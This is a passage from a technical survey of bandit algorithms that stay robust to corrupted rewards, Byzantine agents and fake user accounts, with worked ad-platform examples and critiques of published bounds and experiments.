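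As long as the corrupted fraction β of an agent's neighbours is at most α, any false report that survives lies between two honest reports that the filter has discarded, one above it and one below. It can therefore do no more harm than some mixture of honest reports, even if the attacker falsified every reward behind it. The total corruption C therefore drops out of the regret bound. If each agent has v agents in its neighbourhood, counting itself, the bound per agent is of order

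$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\left(\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log^2 T}{v\,\Delta(a)}+\frac{K\log T}{v\,\Delta}\right)$$

leaving out a factor log(1/Δ) in the second term. It also covers attacked agents that follow the algorithm, since they learn from their neighbours' genuine rewards. Hu and colleagues add that even a strong adversary cannot force linear regret in this case.

When β is larger than α, some false reports may no longer have honest ones on both sides, so their size matters again. The filter still averages at least (1 − 2α)v reports. Corruption of C in an epoch of N rounds therefore shifts the average by at most about 2C/((1 − 2α)vN), and its effect fades over later epochs as in BARBAR. This adds a term of order

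$$\frac{C}{(1-2\alpha)\,v}$$

to each agent's regret. The bots that visit every server fall under this case, because they leave no server uncorrupted. The filter helps only if the false rewards are concentrated in a minority of the agents.

A high α makes the algorithm safer but slower. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) is 3 for α = 1/3 and 10 for α = 0.45, and it applies even if nobody lies.

The bound without C seems too low for very large networks. For a fixed α it falls towards zero as v grows, but the example with arms A and B implies a loss of order α√T that more agents cannot remove. An honest agent cannot avoid this loss by using its own data, because T rewards are too few to detect such a small gap. The problem appears to be in the proof, which writes the trimmed mean as a weighted average of honest reports and treats the weights as fixed in advance. But the weights depend on the reports, so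 lies leave the same kind of small bias as in a trimmed mean of user averages, and more neighbours do not reduce it. For ad A, with α = 10% and a million page views, this bias exceeds the proof's margin of error only once an agent has roughly 10,000 neighbours.

### Experiments with DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues ran simulations of 50,000 rounds with 10 or 20 arms and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared DeMABAR with algorithms by Ghaffari and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, and with Hu and Chen's multi-agent version of BARBAT, whose corruption term is also C/V per agent. They also tested BARBAR and Tsallis-INF with each agent learning alone. The adversary tried to steer agents towards arms with a mean reward of at most 0.5 by setting rewards from better arms to zero until its budget ran out.

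| Agents attacked | Budgets with 10 arms | Budgets with 20 arms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 and 2,000 | 3,000 and 4,000 |
| 3 of 10 | 6,000 and 8,000 | 12,000 and 16,000 |

DeMABAR had the lowest regret in all these tests, while the regret of Zhu and colleagues' algorithm grew almost linearly. That algorithm assumes that an honest agent's own rewards are genuine, which was not true here.

The attack on three agents was less extreme than the theory allows. Altering a reward used at least about 0.5 units of the budget, so even a budget of 16,000 was enough to falsify only about a fifth of the three agents' rewards. The description of the attack is also puzzling, because Hu and colleagues say the adversary changed rewards of 1 to 0, but rewards with means of at most 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would almost never reach 1.

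For these tests, Hu and colleagues used a constant more than 80 times smaller than the one in their theorem. With the original constant and α = 1/3, ten servers would still show ads A and B equally often after a million page views.

A separate test included two Byzantine agents, which lied to their neighbours, in a small network where each honest agent had at most one of them as a neighbour. The liars either reported roughly the opposite of the true means and exaggerated their number of draws, or added random errors to their reports. DeMABAR again did best, but Tsallis-INF did about as well without any communication. The filter seems to have limited the harm from the lies, but the test gives little evidence that sharing data helped.

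Hu and colleagues suspect that the network was too small, and the bounds support this. DeMABAR's main term contains an extra log T, so, ignoring constants, it beats a lone Tsallis-INF learner only if v exceeds log T/(1 − 2α). For 50,000 rounds and α = 1/3, this threshold is about 32 agents in each neighbourhood.

### Recommending arms instead of reporting rewards

Agents can also share less information, as in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020), where n honest and m malicious agents exchange only the names of arms. Each honest agent permanently explores about K/n of the K arms and occasionally asks a random agent to recommend another arm. If some honest agent's permanent set includes the best arm, recommendations eventually spread it to all the honest agents.

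A single malicious agent can ruin this scheme by recommending one bad arm after another until the honest agents have tried them all. But a recommendation is easy to check, because the recipient can draw the arm itself. If the arm does badly, the recipient ignores the agent that recommended it at round t until round t². An agent that recommends a bad arm at round 1,000 is thus out of contact until round 1,000,000. With this rule, Vial and colleagues obtain a regret of order

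$$\left(m+\frac{K}{n}\right)\frac{\log T}{\Delta}$$

per honest agent, plus a term that does not grow with T. The honest agents need not be a majority, since they never average anyone's numbers.

This result assumes that every agent can contact every other. On a sparser network, honest agents can block each other because they recommend bad arms by mistake early in the run, and a malicious neighbour can provoke further mistakes. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, construct a case in which n honest agents stand in a line and the best arm takes on the order of exp(exp(n/3)) rounds to reach the far end. For 12 agents, this is about 5 × 10²³. In their remedy, an agent blocks another only when its own choice of best arm has been stable for some time. On any connected network, the regret then has the same form, with m replaced by the number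 of malicious agents among an agent's direct neighbours.

Suppose 50 agents, five of them malicious, choose among 100 ads for a million rounds. All the agents can contact each other, and every suboptimal ad has the same gap Δ. The table compares the bounds for this case, giving each one's main term as a multiple of (log T)/Δ. It ignores constants but includes the reduction that Zhu and colleagues achieve.

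| Algorithm | What the agents exchange | Main term | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 alone | Nothing | K | 100 |
| Vial and colleagues | Names of arms, occasionally | m + K/n | 7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Averages, every round | At least K/4 | 26 |
| DeMABAR | Totals, once per epoch | K log T/((1 − 2α)V) | 35 |

Recommendations work best here because there are many ads to divide among the agents. With only ads A and B, there is nothing to divide, so recommendations give an agent no advantage over working alone. Sharing averages can still help, because it gives each agent more data about the same two ads.

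## Can corrupted users be identified when honest users differ?

The defences described so far mostly assume that honest users all have the same preferences, but real users' preferences differ. Suppose 900 of a platform's 1,000 users click on ad A with probability 0.6 and on ad B with probability 0.5, while the other 100 have these rates reversed. Those 100 may simply prefer B, or they may be bots that B's owner has programmed to click like people who prefer B. Their clicks have the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can tell these cases apart from the clicks alone.

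A trimmed mean limits the influence of the 100 users whether or not they are honest, so robust averaging does not need to identify corrupted users. Kwon and colleagues count anyone with arbitrary preferences as adversarial, including honest users, so their policy is good only for the majority. If the 100 users really prefer B, they still see A, and the platform loses 0.1 clicks on each of their page views. To serve them better, the platform has to learn which users are alike, and to flag liars as well, it needs an assumption about how honest users can differ.

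### Learning who is alike

*Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that users fall into a small number of groups. The problem is a linear contextual bandit with d features, but the weights now depend on the user and are called the user's *preference vector*. Users in the same group share a vector, and the vectors of different groups are at least a distance g apart. The platform has each user's identifier but not their group.

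Each corrupted user belongs to a group and usually responds as the group's honest members would, but sometimes falsifies a reward after seeing the option, within a total budget of C.

The groups are side information, but the learner has to infer them from the same rewards that some users falsify. Once it finds the groups, it can use the whole group's data to learn about each user. According to *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026), the regret of CLUB, an earlier algorithm designed for honest users, grows roughly with the number of groups instead of the number of users.

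Wang, Yu and colleagues' algorithm, RCLUB-WCU, adds protection against false rewards. It begins with a graph that links every user to every other. Each round then has five steps:

1. When a user arrives, find everyone connected to that user by a chain of links. These people are the presumed group.
2. Fit one preference vector to all the group's past rewards, using the weighted regression of He and colleagues.
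3. Show the option with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Use the new reward to update a separate weighted estimate for this user alone.
5. Remove the user's link to anyone whose individual estimate is too far away.

In the example, the platform at first pools all 1,000 users and favours A. As evidence accumulates, it removes the links between the two kinds of user. Once the last of these links has gone, the 100 users form their own group and begin to see B. The algorithm never restores a link, so the threshold in step 5 has to allow for corruption as well as luck. (The allowance for corruption in the published rule does not shrink as data accumulate, which could keep different groups linked for ever. The proof uses one that does shrink, so the rule probably contains a misprint.)

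Rewards from options unfamiliar for a user get less weight, which only limits the damage if a reward is false. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe these rewards as probably corrupted, but unfamiliarity is not evidence of lying.

### Flagging a user

The detection algorithm, OCCUD, runs at the end of each round. It keeps another estimate for every user, from an ordinary regression in which all rewards have full weight, and compares this with the robust estimate for the user's group. It flags the user if

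$$\lVert \tilde\theta_i-\hat\theta_{V}\rVert > r_i+r_V$$

where θ̃ᵢ is the ordinary estimate for user i and θ̂_V is the robust estimate for the group V. The margin rᵢ covers the bad luck that an honest user might have, and r_V covers luck and corruption in the group's data. After nᵢ rewards from the user, rᵢ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n_i+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa\,n_i}}$$

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and κ measures how much the options' features vary in the direction where they vary least.

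If the only feature is which ad the platform shows, the preference vector is the pair of click rates. Suppose a group's estimate is 0.6 for ad A and 0.5 for ad B, and one member's ordinary estimate is 0.4 and 0.5. The distance between the two estimates is 0.2. Chance could explain that difference until their margins of error add up to less than 0.2, at which point OCCUD flags the member.

OCCUD therefore detects users who depart from their group's preferences, whether or not they are dishonest. A bot that always clicks like someone who prefers B joins the group that prefers B and goes undetected. An honest person whose tastes fit no group, or change halfway through, may look corrupted. The model rules out both cases. RCLUB-WCU does not use the flags, so it continues to learn from flagged users, and the consequences of a false flag depend on what the platform does with it.

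### What the theorems promise

For L users in m groups, the expected regret of RCLUB-WCU on true rewards is of order

$$\left(\frac{C\sqrt d}{g^2\kappa}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)L\log T+d\sqrt{mT}\,\log T+m\,C\,d\log^{1.5}T$$

The part multiplied by L is the loss from finding the groups. Once the algorithm has found them, it loses about d√(mT) through ordinary learning and mCd through corruption, ignoring logarithmic factors. Corruption therefore adds to the loss both during and after the search for groups, and its effect on the search grows with the number of users. Wang, Yu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order d√(mT) + dC. If C is unknown, they recommend using √T in its place, as He and colleagues do, with the same risk if the true corruption is larger.

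The bound is informative only for very long runs. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so κ cannot exceed 1/d. With 1,000 users, 50 features and a million rounds, the term L log T/κ² alone is at least 34 million, even if every user is honest.

The detection theorem applies only after the algorithm has found the right groups. Wang, Yu and colleagues state that a flagged user is then corrupted with probability at least 1 − 5δ. Their proof shows the weaker result that any particular honest user avoids a flag with at least that probability. With 900 honest users and δ = 1%, this bound allows an average of up to 45 false flags. If OCCUD also flagged 45 corrupted users, half of the flags would be wrong. A smaller δ reduces the number of false flags but widens the margins.

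The theorem doesn't guarantee that OCCUD will detect any corrupted users, and a method that never flagged anyone would satisfy it. It also applies only after the groups have been found, which according to the formula takes at least three billion rounds for 1,000 users, 50 features and δ = 1%.

### Experiments

Wang, Yu and colleagues ran their tests for a million rounds. In the main tests, corrupted users reversed the sign of their expected reward during the first 20,000 rounds and were honest afterwards. The synthetic data had 1,000 users in ten equal groups, and 100 of the users were corrupted. Each corrupted user therefore gave about 20 false rewards out of 1,000, and only about 0.2% of all rewards were false.

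RCLUB-WCU had lower regret than six other algorithms on the synthetic data and on three real datasets, although the results appear only as curves. Two of the six were versions of LinUCB, which is not robust, and two were versions of He and colleagues' robust algorithm. In each pair, one version used a single estimate for all users and the other a separate estimate per user. The other two algorithms, CLUB and SCLUB, learn groups but make no allowance for corruption. On the synthetic data, the versions with a single estimate did worst, even the robust one. With so few false rewards, ignoring the differences between honest users increased regret more than ignoring the corruption did.

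In further tests on the Amazon and Yelp data, the corrupted period ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. All the group-based algorithms did worse as it grew longer, but RCLUB-WCU was the least affected.

The detection metric is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The comparison method, GCUD, uses each user's robust estimate in place of the ordinary one and is given the true share of corrupted users.

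| Data | Users | Corrupted | OCCUD after 200,000 rounds | OCCUD after a million | GCUD after a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 | 0.502 |
| Movielens (films) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.492 |
| Amazon (products) | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.840 | 0.518 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 | 0.510 |

GCUD does no better than guessing, probably because the robust estimate hides much of the evidence of lying. OCCUD does much better, but an AUC of 0.855 is still a weak basis for banning people. If suspicion scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 50 of the 100 corrupted users in the synthetic data also flags about 61 honest ones. On the Amazon data, where corruption is rarer, flagging half of the corrupted users (about 25) means also flagging about 108 honest ones.

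The improvement over time is surprising because all the lies came in the first 20,000 rounds and later honest rewards diluted them. Better knowledge of the groups may explain it.

In the tests on real datasets, preferences came from real ratings, but the false rewards followed the same simulated pattern. On Amazon, a user counted as corrupted if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". Such a user may be a fraudster or just have unpopular opinions.

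### Liars without a budget

RCLUB-WCU relies on corrupted users telling the truth most of the time. If 10% of users lie constantly, C grows in proportion to T and the regret bound becomes useless. Kwon and colleagues allow users to lie constantly and to coordinate, but they need honest users to agree. They point out that users who behave arbitrarily could defeat grouping methods by each showing a different preference. The number of groups would then grow with the number of users, but these methods need it to stay small.

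Adversarial users could also all join the same group. Suppose 900 honest users form ten groups of 90, and 100 bots imitate one group until they belong to it. The bots are only 10% of all users but outnumber the honest members of that group, so a trimmed mean within the group doesn't protect it. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning users to groups at random.

Bots might even cause the algorithm to merge two groups. *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen by accident when honest users differ slightly. Suppose the algorithm keeps a link between users whose estimated click rates for A differ by less than 0.04. Users with rates of 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51 then form a chain, and the algorithm pools all four, although the first and last differ by 0.09. An attacker could presumably use fake accounts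 to build such a chain on purpose. To limit the problem, Wang, Liu and colleagues pool a user's data only with data from directly linked users, but they did not test this against adversaries.

Detection in this setting has received little attention since. Wang (2025) calls the online detection of malicious users "an important but open research area" in *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that includes RCLUB-WCU and OCCUD.

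### Small differences between honest users

Kwon and colleagues briefly consider honest users with similar but not identical preferences. If no policy's average reward differs by more than η between any two honest users, Robust MCB can still find a common policy whose loss for each honest user is of order η + ε, because its robust estimators tolerate small changes in the data. The platform can then refine this policy for each user separately, using only that user's own data, so other users' lies cannot affect the refinement.

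In Wang, Liu and colleagues' model, members of a group share a preference vector, but each person's expected reward for an option may deviate from the prediction by up to η. The regret is of order

$$\eta\,T\sqrt{md\log T}+d\sqrt{mT}\,\log T$$

The first term grows in proportion to T, and a term of order ηT√d is provably unavoidable. More data cannot remove this loss because the deviations follow no pattern the learner could discover.

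If each user has a stable preference vector, learning separately for each user eventually works as well as sharing data. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits*, determine when this happens for honest users whose vectors vary around a common mean, with standard deviation τ in each entry. With L users and d features, sharing gives its full benefit until each user has supplied about d/(Lτ²) rewards, and almost none after about d/τ². For ten users, two features and τ = 0.05, these limits are 80 and 800 rewards per user, ignoring constants. Their algorithm uses shared data to discard poor options, then learns separately for each user when the remaining decisions require more precision than shared data can provide. If some users might lie, there is even more reason to separate at that point, because pooling would add risk without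 any gain.

### The cost to honest minorities

Researchers on recommender systems call honest users with unusual tastes *grey sheep*. *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering* finds them using ideas from outlier detection, which may equally well turn up fake accounts. *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) criticises earlier detectors of fake profiles for misclassifying many genuine ones. If a platform discards the data of everyone it flags, it stops learning what the wrongly flagged users like.

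Methods that flag nobody can still disadvantage a minority, as with the 100 users who prefer B. Similar evidence comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that most defences there treat the most tightly clustered updates as the honest ones. They found that when honest participants have different data, a tight cluster of honest updates can lie far from the average of all honest updates. A defence that relies on this cluster then neglects other honest participants. *Can private machine learning be fair* (2025) likewise reports that three robust training methods can make the model unfair.

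## How much protection do a few verified rewards give?

Defences that rely on user identifiers need enough honest users, but a *verified reward*, which is guaranteed to be genuine, helps even if every other record is false. Rangi and colleagues propose this defence in the same paper as their attack on efficient algorithms. In any round, their learner may pay to see the true reward of the arm it has drawn, instead of a record that the adversary may have altered.

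For example, a platform that earns commission on sales could ask the bank whether a customer paid. A sensor network could read some of its measurements over a secure channel. The check must suit the type of fraud. A secure channel stops an attacker from altering records on their way to the platform, but it doesn't filter out clicks made by a bot. The check must also uncover rewards that the adversary has hidden, so the platform can't check only the purchases that appear in its records.

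For future work, Rangi and colleagues suggest a weaker check that reveals only whether a record is false. If the rewards are clicks, this would be as good as a check that reveals the true reward, because a false "no click" must have been a click.

### Verify first, then ignore the rewards

The simplest algorithm is Secure-ETC, where ETC stands for "explore then commit":

1. Explore with a method that finds the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T, such as active arm elimination, and verify every reward.
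2. Once the method has settled on an arm, draw that arm for the rest of the run and ignore its rewards.

The adversary cannot alter the rewards in the first phase, and the learner ignores the rewards in the second, so the amount of corruption makes no difference. Choosing the wrong arm could lose ΔT clicks, but this happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds less than one click to the expected loss. The expected regret is of order log T/Δ(a) and the expected number of verifications is of order log T/Δ(a)², each summed over the inferior arms.

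In the running example, elimination typically needs about 11,000 verified showings of each ad, so the platform verifies about 2.2% of its million page views. It loses about 1,100 clicks, as it would on honest data, even if bots falsify all the other records. For a billion page views, it needs about 33,000 verifications, or 0.003% of the total.

Much of this effort is needed because the platform doesn't know the gap. If it knew that one ad was better by 0.1, but not which, about 1,400 verified showings of each would reduce the risk of a wrong choice to one in a million. The next table gives the total for both ads over a million page views.

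| Gap | Verifications, gap unknown | Verifications, gap known | Loss from always showing the worse ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,500 | 700 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2,800 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 88,000 | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | More than a million | 276,000 | 10,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of verifications. A learner that fixes this number in advance cannot guarantee logarithmic regret for every gap, so Rangi and colleagues base the decision to stop on the evidence collected so far. In a rare unlucky run, Secure-ETC may keep verifying until the end. It also cannot detect whether visitors tire of ad A after it has committed to that ad.

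### Secure-UCB

Rangi and colleagues also offer an algorithm for those who would rather mix exploration with exploitation. Secure-UCB works as follows, where N(a) is the number of verified rewards from arm a:

1. Draw every arm once and verify its reward.
2. In each later round, draw the arm with the highest average verified reward plus √(400 log T / N(a)).
3. Keep a cautious estimate D of the smallest gap. This is the lower end of the leading arm's confidence interval minus the highest upper end among the other arms, or zero if the intervals overlap.
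4. If N(a) is at most 1200 log T / D², verify the new reward and update the arm's average. Otherwise, ignore the reward.

The proof shows that the algorithm stops choosing an inferior arm after about 900 log T/Δ² verified draws of that arm. The limit in step 4 is higher than this for every inferior arm, because D very probably does not exceed the smallest gap. So if the algorithm leaves a reward unverified, the arm that produced it is almost certainly the best one.

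In practice, Secure-UCB also commits to one arm, as Secure-ETC does. An unverified round changes no average or count, so after the first one the algorithm keeps drawing the same arm without verification until the end. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they explore, but Secure-UCB also has much larger constants. For ads A and B, the limit in step 4 is at least 1.66 million, so the platform would verify all of its million page views and still lose about 17,000 clicks.

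### Why fewer than log T verifications are not enough

Suppose the adversary replaces every unverified reward with zero, so the learner can learn only from its verified rewards. After N verified rewards, the chance that the wrong arm looks better is at least about e^(−hN), where h depends on how much the arms' rewards differ. A learner that stops verifying at that point loses about ΔT × e^(−hN) over the run. Keeping this loss to order log T requires N to be at least about (log T)/h.

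Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of verifications grows only as log T raised to a power below one, the regret exceeds every fixed power of log T. For ads A and B, h is about 0.02, so log T/h is about 700. Secure-ETC uses about thirty times that many verifications, but the number grows with T at the best possible rate.

### A fixed limit on verification

Now suppose the learner may verify at most b rewards. (Rangi and colleagues write B, which is the name of an ad here.) If the adversary can corrupt everything else, they prove that any algorithm's expected regret can be as large as order

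$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{b}}$$

In the proof, one arm chosen at random has a mean reward slightly above one half, and the others have a mean of exactly one half. The adversary replaces every unverified reward with a fair coin toss. With b/K verified rewards per arm, the learner cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than √(K/b), so it may lose about that much in every round. For two ads, a million page views and b = 10,000, the proof gives a loss of at least about 800 clicks when the gap is 0.0035.

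This is consistent with Secure-ETC succeeding with order log T verifications, because that result holds for a fixed gap. Here, the gap may be just too small for the learner's verification budget. Without corruption, a good algorithm can keep its regret to order √(KT) whatever the gaps are. To match that against an unlimited adversary, it needs a number of verifications proportional to T.

If each verification counts as one lost reward, the learner has to balance b against T√(K/b). The total loss is then at least of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million page views, ignoring constants. The same power of T appears in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), which covers bandits where observing any reward adds to the learner's loss. The two problems are similar because a reward that the adversary has replaced with a coin toss gives the learner no more information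 than a missing one.

### Secure-BARBAR

When the adversary's budget C is also limited, verified rewards can serve as a check on the others. Secure-BARBAR adds this check to BARBAR:

1. Give each arm b/K verifications and use them on its first draws.
2. Remember the average of each arm's verified rewards.
3. At the end of each epoch, compare the arm's new average with its verified average. If they differ by more than a set margin, move the new average back to the edge of the margin.
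4. Use the adjusted averages to plan the next epoch, as in BARBAR.

The margin is one sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap plus √(K ln(2/β)/(2b)), where β is the allowed probability that the verified averages mislead the learner. With 10,000 verified showings of each ad and β = 1%, the second part is 0.016. However many clicks the bots erase, they can then move the estimate for A only slightly beyond what the verified data allow. Against a weak adversary, the regret is of order

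$$K\min\left\{C,\;T\sqrt{\frac{K}{b}}\right\}+\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of arms, the corruption term is of order min(C, T/√b), and the learner need not know C. (The proof also contains a term b for losses during verification, which the theorem omits.)

If C = ρT, where ρ is the corruption rate, verification lowers this bound once b exceeds K/ρ², whatever the length of the run. With two ads, that means 20,000 verifications at a corruption rate of 1% and two million at 0.1%. The lower rate requires more because there is less damage to prevent. The logarithmic factors raise these numbers further. With both failure probabilities at 1%, the 20,000 becomes about 60 million, which is more than a run of a million page views contains.

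Even without the logarithms, the platform could do better with a simpler method. The bound of order C is useful only if ρ is below the gap. A learner with K/ρ² verified rewards then has more than K/Δ², which is roughly enough to find the best arm directly. In the running example, the platform could verify 1,000 showings of each ad and commit to the one with more clicks. The risk of a wrong choice is below one in 20,000, and the expected loss is about 105 clicks against any adversary, strong or weak. More generally, this method loses at most about b + T√(K/b), apart from logarithms. Secure-BARBAR is useful when verifications are too scarce for this method and corruption may be low.

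### Strong adversaries

Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for a strong adversary, using an elimination algorithm that is given C. They leave open what a learner can achieve when C is unknown. Verifying first and then committing already limits the damage from heavy corruption, but it is difficult to combine that protection with a loss of order C when corruption is light.

Without verified rewards, a strong adversary can force linear regret on any learner that does well on honest data. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the known argument to linear problems with normally distributed noise. If a learner's regret on honest data is at most R, corruption of order R/d can make its regret linear, where d is the number of features. It is unclear how much a limited number of verified rewards would help.

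*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to an answer, for a team of agents facing a strong adversary. The agents recommend arms to each other, with confidence intervals calculated only from verified rewards. Once the team has verified on the order of K log T/Δ² rewards, where Δ is the smallest gap, every agent can settle on the best arm and the regret no longer depends on C. With fewer verifications, the regret guarantee is of order C, and the algorithm uses the value of C in its confidence intervals. In simulations where corruption grew in proportion to the number of draws, regret dropped sharply near the predicted number of verifications. The theory includes no gradual improvement below that number, so the question still appears to be open when C is unknown.

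### Combining verified and ordinary records

Secure-ETC discards every ordinary record, which wastes information if most of them are true. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both ordinary and verified records to choose among customer-service systems. A language model scores every transcript for about one cent each, and a human can review a transcript for about 20 cents. The model's scores are biased, and the bias may differ between systems, so the scores alone can't reliably identify the best system, however many there are.

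Choosing which records to audit introduces another bias. Suppose bots erase a tenth of A's clicks, so that its recorded click rate is 0.54. The platform suspects the non-clicks, audits a random 10% of them, and finds that 13% of the audited records were really clicks. The audited results therefore average 0.13, far below A's true rate of 0.6. Ao and colleagues instead start from the recorded rate and add the corrections, each divided by the probability of an audit. Each erased click that the platform finds then counts as ten, which adds 0.06 and brings the estimate back to 0.6. Recorded clicks must also have some chance of being audited, in case the bots invent some.

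If 1% of records are false, these corrections have about 1/24 the variance of the clicks, so the platform needs roughly 1/24 as many random audits for the same precision. Ao and colleagues' formal cost bound does not reflect this saving, because it allows for the worst possible corrections at the lowest audit rate. In their test on support tickets, the algorithm chose the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by about 90%. Ao and colleagues assume that biases do not react to the learner. The corrected average would also be right in expectation against an adversary who must choose each record before the platform decides at random whether to audit it.

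Trusted past data can replace new verifications. According to *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026), an algorithm called HUCB1 used past rewards to tighten UCB1's confidence intervals as early as 2012. But genuine records may be out of date, and *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) finds that a learner needs further information to benefit from such records. The paper gives the learner an upper limit on the difference between old and new mean rewards. If each ad's click rate may have moved by up to 0.03, the gap between two ads may have changed by up to 0.06, so a past gap of 0.1 still shows which ad is better but a gap of 0.05 does not.

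*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) aims to use past data when they are sound and discard them when they are misleading. Such methods assume that the new rewards are reliable and the old ones may not be. A platform with audited past data and suspected bots has the opposite problem, so it cannot tell which records to trust just because the old and new ones disagree.

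### Verification and identifiers compared

User identifiers require no extra work for each record, but some error remains however many users there are. Verifying rewards works even if users are dishonest or never return, and the error shrinks towards zero as the learner verifies more rewards.

The number of verified rewards needed grows with the number of things to learn. For 1,000 equally common keywords, five ads and an accuracy of 0.05, the platform would need about two million, ignoring constant factors. The method of Kwon and colleagues would need no verified rewards, but it would need about 200 page views from each of 430,000 users, at least two thirds of whom would have to be honest.

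A learner that has user identifiers can also use each audit to judge whoever sent the record. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) applies this to human or AI evaluators who rate a system's actions. An evaluator may be honest about arithmetic but biased about politics, and most evaluators may be biased on the same subject.

Without audits, no algorithm can cope with such a majority. Suppose three of ten evaluators honestly prefer action 1, three liars prefer action 2 by the same margin, and the other four give every action the same score. If action 2 is really better, the first two groups may simply have exchanged roles, and the scores look the same. (In the published proof the liars give the same scores in both cases, which would reveal the answer, but this arrangement avoids the problem.)

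Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm audits each round with a fixed probability p and uses the audits to learn which evaluators to trust on which subjects. It then weights all their scores by that trust. The regret has a term of order √(Tv/p), where v measures how complicated the pattern of lies is, and another of order d√T. A third term grows linearly with T unless the trusted evaluators are unbiased.

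Ghasemi and Crowley tested the algorithm with ten simulated evaluators, of whom two were honest, three lied in some contexts and five praised every action. The algorithm's regret levelled off, while taking the median of the scores did worse than ignoring the corruption. Auditing about 5% of rounds was enough for the algorithm to learn whom to trust, but auditing less than about 1% was not. They list an audit-only learner as a comparison but do not discuss its results, so it is hard to tell how much the evaluators' scores contributed. Their guarantee does not cover an adversary who can corrupt the audits.

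## When do user identifiers stop protecting the learner?

Robust averaging works only if enough accounts are honest, whereas audits work against any number of dishonest users. Kwon and colleagues prove their guarantees when the fraction α of adversarial users is below one third. They also assume that identifiers stay fixed, that nobody tampers with honest users' rewards and that no user is far more active than another. Any of these assumptions can fail on a real ad platform.

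### How many accounts an attacker needs

If a platform has L honest users and an attacker adds F false accounts, α is F/(L + F). To reach a given α, the attacker therefore needs

$$F=\frac{\alpha L}{1-\alpha}$$

false accounts. Taking over existing accounts requires only αL of them, because each theft also removes an honest user. The table gives the numbers for a platform that starts with 90,000 honest users.

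| Adversarial fraction | New false accounts | Stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 909 | 900 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| One third | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| One half | 90,000 | 45,000 |

When half the accounts are false, no method that uses only the clicks can work, because the false accounts can behave exactly like honest users who prefer ad B.

These figures assume that the platform assigns ads to users at random, which gives every ad about the same share of false accounts. If users choose what to rate, an attacker can have every false account rate the same item. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) point out in *DSybil* that often only 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item. If 1% of 90,000 honest users vote on an item, 900 false accounts can cast as many votes as they do, even though the false accounts make up only about 1% of all accounts.

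### Tampering, uneven activity and a wrong α

A stolen account counts as adversarial for the whole run, even if its owner supplied honest clicks for months, but its share of α is easy to account for. Tampering that reaches every account is much worse. Suppose malware or a fault in the platform's logging erases one in six clicks on ad A, whoever makes them. Every user's click rate for A then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as for ad B. No user stands out, so trimming user averages cannot recover the difference between the two ads.

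Uneven activity causes a different problem. The trimmed mean gives every user equal weight, so a very active bot has no more influence than a less active one. But the learner has to wait for the least active users, and the number of interactions it needs grows in proportion to the ratio between the most and least active users' activity. It could shorten the wait by ignoring users with fewer than 100 page views, but bots can easily reach 100. If a platform has 900 honest users and 100 bots, and only 180 of the honest users reach that number, the bots make up 36% of the remaining accounts, which is above the limit of one third.

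The learner must also choose how much to trim, and it cannot reliably estimate α from the data. Trimming too little can reverse the ranking. Suppose 20% of users are bots that never click on A and always click on B, and the platform trims only 10% at each end. With 100 showings per user, half the bots remain after trimming, and the estimates are about 0.51 for A and 0.57 for B. Trimming 20% at each end gives about 0.58 for A and 0.52 for B, which is the correct order. But an attacker who can easily open accounts can exceed any limit the platform sets.

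### Limiting influence by past usefulness

In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. Van Roy and Yan give the example of a vendor who opens several accounts to praise its own product and criticise its competitors' products. A platform that cannot prevent this can still give each new account almost no influence until that account has proved useful.

The Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise, does this for a system that predicts what a particular person will like. Call her Alice. The algorithm works as follows:

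1. When someone rates an item, record how much the rating changes the prediction for Alice.
2. If Alice later rates the item herself, calculate whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate, and adjust the rater's credit accordingly.
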